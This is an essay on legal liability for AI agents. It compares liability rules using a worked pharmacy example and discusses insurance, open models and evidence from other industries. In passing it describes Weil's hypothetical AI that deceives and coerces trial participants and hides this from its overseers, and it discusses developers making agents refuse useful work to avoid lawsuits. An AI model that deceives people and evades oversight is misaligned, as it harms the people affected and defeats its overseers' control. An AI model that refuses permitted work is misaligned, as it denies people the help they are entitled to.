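Guido Calabresi, an American judge and legal scholar, argued that liability should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", roughly the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts* quotes his test from a 1972 article with Jon Hirschoff. A court looks for the party "in the best position to make the cost-benefit analysis" between accidents and precautions, and to act on it. The court puts the cost on that party without deciding whether anyone was careless, and leaves that party to decide which precautions are worth paying for.

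Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* applies a version of this test to physical injuries. He would hold manufacturers and deployers liable without fault, partly because he thinks consumers' biases keep them from responding to the threat of a loss. That is a good reason not to leave the loss with a family whose AI agent runs their home. But it doesn't help a court choose between a developer and a business that deploys the developer's product, since both can respond to liability.

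Putting all liability on one party also works badly when two parties should each take precautions. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) uses the example of drivers and cyclists. If drivers must pay for every accident, they take care, but a cyclist who expects full payment for a damaged bicycle has no financial reason to watch the road. One solution is to keep drivers strictly liable but make careless cyclists bear their own losses. Cyclists then take care to avoid losing their compensation, and drivers take care because they must compensate careful cyclists.

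Herbosch applies similar reasoning to AI agents. He wants developers and deployers to share liability to people who never chose to rely on an AI agent, such as a patient whose doctor uses one. The deployer's share would be larger if it understood the agent's limits better, so the developer would have a reason to explain them.

### One failure and two precautions

Suppose, using invented figures, that the AI agent that prepares a pharmacy's prescriptions has a 5 per cent chance each year of a failure that costs patients $1,000,000. The developer, which trained the model and built the agent, can spend $5,000 a year on alignment work that cuts the chance to 2 per cent. The pharmacy can spend $8,000 a year on having a pharmacist check changed doses, which halves whatever chance remains. The patients cannot protect themselves, and both companies have enough money to pay for the harm.

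| Precautions | Chance of failure | Expected loss | Cost of precautions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Oversight alone | 2.5% | $25,000 | $8,000 | $33,000 |
| Alignment work alone | 2% | $20,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| Both | 1% | $10,000 | $13,000 | $23,000 |

The best result is for both companies to take precautions. But each company considers only its own costs, and those depend on the liability rule.

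| Who is liable | What the developer does | What the pharmacy does | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pharmacy alone | Skips alignment work, which would cost it $5,000 and save it nothing | Pays for oversight, because $33,000 is less than $50,000 | $33,000 |
| The developer alone | Does alignment work, because $25,000 is less than $50,000 | Skips oversight, which would save it nothing | $25,000 |
| Each for half | Does alignment work, because $15,000 is less than $25,000 | Skips oversight, because $10,000 is less than $13,000 | $25,000 |
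| The developer, unless the pharmacy skipped oversight | Does alignment work, because $15,000 is less than $25,000 | Pays for oversight, because $8,000 is less than $20,000 | $23,000 |

Of these rules, only the last, comparative fault, produces both precautions. Under the equal split, the pharmacy won't spend $8,000 on oversight that prevents $10,000 of expected loss, because half of that saving goes to the developer. No other fixed split works either. The pharmacy would have to bear at least 80 per cent of the loss for oversight to be worth its cost, and the developer at least a third for alignment work to be worth its cost, which adds up to more than the whole loss. Comparative fault can do better because each company's share depends on how careless it was.

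A negligence rule could also produce both precautions. If the developer had to pay only when it had skipped the alignment work, it would spend the $5,000 to avoid liability. The pharmacy would then face the remaining $20,000 of expected loss and would pay for oversight. But the court would have to know how much alignment work was reasonable and whether the developer had done it. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) gives research and development as an example of conduct that is difficult to include in a negligence standard, and much alignment work is research and development. A court can far more easily find out whether a pharmacist checked a prescription. Under the last rule in the table, the court would still need some knowledge of what developers can do to decide how much oversight to demand.

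Autonomy matters in this model because it affects how much oversight can achieve. If the AI agent worked so fast that the pharmacist could stop only one failure in ten, both precautions would cost $31,000, compared with $25,000 for alignment work alone. Having the pharmacist check doses would waste money, and making the developer alone liable would give the best result. This is the strongest economic case for moving responsibility to the developer as autonomy increases. It doesn't apply to an AI agent that makes many choices by itself but waits long enough for someone to stop the dangerous ones.

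### When a contract could do as well

The economist Ronald Coase showed that if bargaining is free and everyone is well informed, the parties will agree on the best precautions whoever is liable. Suppose only the pharmacy is liable. It expects costs of $33,000 a year, or $18,000 if the developer does the alignment work, so it would pay the developer up to $15,000 to do it. The work costs the developer $5,000. If the pharmacy pays $7,000, both companies gain, and their combined costs fall from $33,000 to $23,000.

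The pharmacy can't easily tell whether it has received what it paid for. With oversight in place, it should expect a failure about once in 100 years if the developer did the work and once in 40 years if it didn't. It could use the product for a decade without learning which is true. Herbosch thinks competition would reward better AI agents if deployers were fully informed, but he doubts they can be, because even developers can't fully predict what their systems will do.

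A contract could avoid this problem by having the developer promise to pay for any failure unless the pharmacy had skipped oversight, which reproduces the last rule in the table. The promise would cost a developer about $10,000 a year in expected payments if it had done the alignment work and about $25,000 if it hadn't. A careful developer could therefore charge less for the promise, which would help customers identify it. A large hospital group might be able to negotiate such a promise, but smaller customers usually get standard terms like Cursor's, which cap what the developer pays whether or not it was careful.

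Contracts are also limited because neither company would have a reason to bargain over patients' losses if patients had no claim against either. And if a thousand pharmacies used the same AI agent, each would prefer the others to pay for alignment work that might protect them all. If the developer were liable, it would bear the combined losses from all thousand.

A contract can also undo a good rule. If the developer's standard terms required the pharmacy to reimburse the developer for every payment to a patient, the developer would have no reason to do alignment work, as in the table's first row. The model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would ban such terms for the most powerful models.

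### Developers that keep their distance

Suppose the developer could also monitor the AI agent for $1,000 a year and so halve the remaining chance of failure. If both companies were already taking precautions, monitoring would be well worth the money because it would cut the expected loss from $10,000 to $5,000. But suppose the law made the developer liable only if it monitored the AI agent or intervened in its work, and otherwise left the loss with the pharmacy. The developer would pay at least $11,000 a year if it monitored ($1,000 for monitoring, $5,000 for alignment work and $5,000 in expected liability) and nothing if it did neither. It would therefore choose not to monitor, and it would also stop the alignment work because it would no longer bear any loss. The total would go back up to $33,000.

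Franchisors face a similar choice. In *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza* (2014), the California Supreme Court held that Domino's was not vicariously liable for a supervisor's alleged sexual harassment of an employee at a franchised restaurant. Domino's set detailed standards for the pizzas but left hiring, supervision and discipline to the restaurant's owner. A franchisor that wants to avoid such liability has a reason to inspect the kitchen closely but take little part in how managers treat their staff.

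Uber's conduct in California is more direct evidence. In January 2020 a state law made it much harder for companies to classify workers as independent contractors. Uber began showing Californian drivers a passenger's destination before they accepted a trip, and later let them set their own fares. In November 2020 voters exempted app-based drivers from the law, and in 2021 Uber withdrew the fare-setting feature and restricted the destination information. The timing strongly suggests that Uber gave up control to avoid becoming an employer and took it back once that risk had passed. The drivers gained some freedom, but a developer that gives up control of an AI agent may lose its ability to notice that the agent is failing.

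The remedy is to base liability on the developer's power to intervene, whether or not it uses that power. The EU's product liability rules largely do this for manufacturers that can send updates. A developer can still avoid liability by giving up the power, for example by selling a copy that it cannot update, but customers might dislike having to fix the faults themselves.

### Avoiding blame without preventing harm

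Deployers can also change their behaviour to shed liability. Interface's proposal would move liability towards the developer as autonomy increases, so a pharmacy could switch off its approval step, save $8,000 and reduce its liability. After a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders similarly warned that if businesses could use faulty AI as an excuse, they would have another reason to replace human writers, lawyers or doctors with it (quoted in Willison, 2026). The last rule in the table removes this reward because it returns the loss to a deployer that switches off a worthwhile approval step. The developer could also charge more for the autonomous mode, or refuse to sell it for dangerous tasks.

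But that rule encourages deployers to keep a human reviewer for appearances. Suppose a court would accept as oversight a $1,000 reviewer who approves every dose without reading it. The pharmacy would hire that reviewer instead of spending $8,000 on a real check. The chance of failure would stay at 2 per cent, and the total expected cost would be $26,000, which is worse than having no reviewer at all. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a related unfairness, in which the person who approves the last step is exposed to liability but the designer of the component that caused the error is not.

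Courts should ask what the reviewer could realistically have caught. A pharmacy could show this by occasionally planting wrong doses and recording how many the pharmacist found. If the pharmacist never had time to read the prescriptions, the court should treat the pharmacy as having skipped oversight and should not blame him.

Developers may avoid tests whose results could be used against them in court. Paul Ohm remarked that OpenAI's published reports would read like an indictment if they were about an employee, which gives other companies a reason not to publish theirs. Negligence law partly counters this incentive. In a 1932 American case, the owner of two tugboats was liable because they had no working radios to receive a storm warning, even though few tugs carried them. *Operational Agency* suggests that a developer is in an even weaker position than the tugboats' owner if it ignores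 risk signals it already has. So a developer can't safely rely on ignorance, although an injured person may find it hard to prove which tests a careful company would have run.

Yao's remedy for missing logs is to count them against the company that controlled them, which makes it risky not to keep logs. Strict liability goes further because the developer must pay whether or not it knew of the fault. A test that finds the fault can therefore only save it money, though that advantage weakens if knowing about the fault also exposes the developer to punitive damages or prosecution.

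Another solution comes from aviation. American pilots can report mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and regulators will usually not penalise an unintentional violation that a pilot reports promptly. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes an AI incident database modelled on this system. Protection for reports should not extend to the underlying logs, or injured people would lose the evidence they need.

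Developers can also reduce their legal risk by making an AI agent refuse useful work. A pharmacy's AI agent that declined every prescription with a changed dose would rarely double a dose by mistake, but it would be no better at preparing prescriptions. Research on doctors provides some evidence for this concern. Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan (1996) studied elderly American heart patients and found that laws directly limiting malpractice liability reduced hospital spending by 5 to 9 per cent, without a substantial effect on deaths or complications. Apparently, some of the treatment given under stricter liability had protected doctors more than patients.

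Competition will discourage some of this caution, because customers will choose more useful products. Courts can help by comparing a design with realistic alternatives, including what users would lose under them. They can also recognise that a refusal can cause harm, for instance if an AI agent stops halfway through a prescription refill and the patient goes without her medicine. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, points out that a safety feature typically has a goal such as "filter harmful content", so any failure to prevent that harm could count as a malfunction, however good the design. Strict liability for each failure would be a "perfection tax", which a developer could reduce by leaving the safety feature out.

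### Paying for near misses

The companies in the pharmacy example can afford to pay for the harm. Gabriel Weil is more concerned with catastrophes that no company could pay for, such as an AI system helping terrorists build a biological weapon. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes making AI developers strictly liable for the harm they cause and adding punitive damages when a smaller harm shows that they took an uninsurable risk.

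Weil prefers strict liability to negligence because negligence would only require developers to follow well-established safety practices. Nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI systems reliably safe, so following those practices may not be enough. Strict liability gives developers a reason to look for better methods, because they expect to pay for every failure. He also thinks it is easier for courts to apply, because they don't have to decide what reasonable care requires in a highly technical field.

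In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. The developer would then pay for the risk of catastrophe while the developer still exists and the courts still function.

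American law would have to change a good deal for this to work. Courts normally require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, and Weil accepts that most cases of AI harm would not meet that test. His award is also 200 times the participants' losses, but the US Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. Jurors would also have to estimate the chance of something that never happened. Weil replies that a regulator setting safety rules must estimate the same risk before any failure has shown how the system behaves.

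The award may also be too small. If only one such risky deployment in ten led to a lawsuit, a developer would expect to pay $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk. When defendants sometimes escape liability, Shavell's general solution is to divide the damages by the chance of having to pay. That would raise this award to $20 billion. Many companies could not pay that much, which is the problem the proposal was meant to solve.

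Weil recognises that his proposal depends on warning shots, smaller harms that reveal the larger risk. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he agreed that liability could push companies to eliminate these smaller harms without doing much to prevent a catastrophe. For example, a developer might train a model never to deceive people in clinical trials but leave its wider tendency to deceive untouched. He would make punitive damages depend heavily on how strongly the risks of smaller harms and catastrophe are correlated, so that companies gain most from work that reduces both, but measuring that correlation is an unsolved research problem.

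### Companies that cannot pay, open models and innovation

Liability gives a company less reason to do alignment work if the company cannot pay the full damages. Suppose the pharmacy's developer has only $200,000 and is liable under the last rule in the table. With oversight in place, alignment work cuts the chance of failure from 2.5 to 1 per cent, but the most the developer can lose is $200,000, so the work saves it only $3,000 a year, and it won't spend $5,000 for that. It would need assets of about $333,000 before the work was worth doing. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes the same point about a disaster that kills a million people. Once the damages would bankrupt the company, it has no financial reason to prevent the harm from getting worse.

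Shavell lists several remedies for cases where a liable party can't pay, including minimum asset requirements, safety regulation and holding liable another party that has some control over that one. The last remedy could justify keeping a deployer liable when a small agent builder goes bankrupt, as the AI LEAD Act would. Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance in amounts that rise with their models' dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy a system unless it persuaded an insurer that the system was safe enough or raised the capital to cover the risk itself.

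Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are a harder problem. Their developer cannot monitor or correct the copies, and the person who misuses one may be unknown or unable to pay damages. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of one of its models to build a weapon. But he sees no way to hold Meta liable if its release helped rivals catch up and the added competition led another company to take less care, so he thinks open models may need direct regulation. Strict liability could also end some free releases, including those that let outside researchers study how models behave. Legislators would have to decide whether the added safety is worth losing those releases.

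The usual objection to liability is that it discourages innovation. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) describes Kevin Frazier's argument that differing state rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers. Weil's general reply is that strict liability, properly applied, stops only projects whose risks exceed their expected benefits. If AI brings benefits that developers aren't paid for, he would rather subsidise those benefits than excuse developers from paying for harm. Herbosch gives these benefits more weight, because a safer car also protects people who never bought it. But he recognises that reducing the developer's liability leaves victims with the loss, and suggests that insurance schemes or public money might cover part of it.

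Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI and Liability*, accept that companies may be unable to run AI lawyers or doctors profitably if they are liable for what those systems say and do. That position is reasonable if the systems do more harm than good, but less persuasive if an imperfect AI doctor would be a patient's only doctor.

Other scholars accept liability but doubt that it should be strict, or that it is enough. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) calls strict liability for all AI harms a siren song. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main rule for companies that develop and release general-purpose models. Ramakrishnan (2026) also considers regulation before harm occurs "urgently required". Weil does not reject regulation entirely, so much of the disagreement is about whether to rely mainly on liability or on regulation. The case for regulation is stronger for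 a catastrophe that no defendant could pay for and no smaller accident would foreshadow.

### Insurers withdraw

Most companies respond to liability through the price of insurance. In the pharmacy example, an insurer that could verify alignment work would charge the developer about $10,000 a year if it did the work and $25,000 if it didn't. The developer would readily spend $5,000 on the work to save $15,000 in premiums. If the insurer couldn't verify the work, it would have to charge every developer the same, and a fully insured developer would save nothing by doing it. Shavell explains that insurers in this position usually sell only partial cover, so that the customer still bears some of the loss.

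Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI from their ordinary policies. Carrier Management (2026) describes three standard exclusions for generative AI from ISO, a company that drafts policy wording for American insurers. The broadest removes injury, property damage and advertising claims involving generative AI from general liability policies. In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional errors. As of July 2026, nobody knew how many insurers had adopted the ISO wording. Older policies may still cover AI, because nothing in them excludes it.

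CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of them. Specialist policies that cover AI pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, while Anthropic agreed to pay a single $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. Insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist. They also fear that one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once.

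These exclusions have mixed effects on alignment work. A rich developer without insurance bears its own losses, which should make it more careful. A small developer may go bankrupt after a large claim, and no insurer will have inspected its safeguards first. Insurers have often improved safety by setting conditions for cover, and American fire codes began that way. CSIS complains that insurers are mostly refusing to cover AI instead. Their withdrawal also weakens Weil's proposal, because requiring insurance amounts to a ban if no insurer will sell enough of it.

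CSIS wants independent organisations to verify companies' safeguards, which would also help customers who can't judge alignment work for themselves. It proposes public support for catastrophic losses, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the liability of nuclear power companies and requires them to insure up to the limit. Weil rejects that model for AI because developers would no longer bear the cost of the worst outcomes. He is right that this would weaken their incentive to do alignment work. The government could pay victims first and then recover what it can from the developer, which would leave less of the cost with the public.

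### Evidence from other industries

Studies of other products suggest that liability can encourage investment in safer designs, but only up to a point. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) compared American manufacturers and found that low to moderate liability costs were associated with more research and new products, while very high costs were associated with less. For the average company in their data, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15 per cent. They measured all product research, not just research on safety.

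Liability can also lead suppliers to stop selling to some customers. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022) studied American medical implants after lawsuits in the early 1990s made plastics suppliers fear liability. Some suppliers stopped selling to implant makers, and innovation in implants fell sharply, although innovation in the plastics did not. A model developer could likewise refuse to serve hospitals or banks instead of improving its model for them.

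More liability doesn't always reduce accidents. Price Fishback (1987) found that deaths in American coal mines rose when states replaced negligence with workers' compensation, under which employers pay for injuries without proof of fault. Supervising miners underground was expensive, and the miners may have taken more risks once they were sure of compensation. This resembles the pharmacy that stops checking doses because the developer will pay. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell himself reviewed studies of cars, small aircraft and a childhood vaccine, and found none that showed a statistically significant effect of product liability on accidents. They think regulation and concern for reputation already give makers of widely sold products much of their incentive to make them safe. This reasoning applies less to AI agents, which are more lightly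 regulated and whose faults customers may not recognise.

No published study seems to have measured whether the threat of liability changes what AI developers spend on alignment work, and companies don't publish comparable figures for that spending. Nguyen and colleagues believe that joint and several liability would lead companies to invest more in alignment, but their experiment tested jurors, not companies. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports a similar prediction among legal scholars that liability would encourage safer design.

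Companies' responses to lawsuits are only weak evidence of how liability affects alignment work. After Megan Garcia and other parents sued Character.AI, the company introduced a more restrictive model for teenagers and later barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. The new model changed how the product behaved, while the ban only removed the users most likely to sue. Journalists and regulators were also pressing the company at the time, so it is unclear how much of either change was due to the lawsuits.
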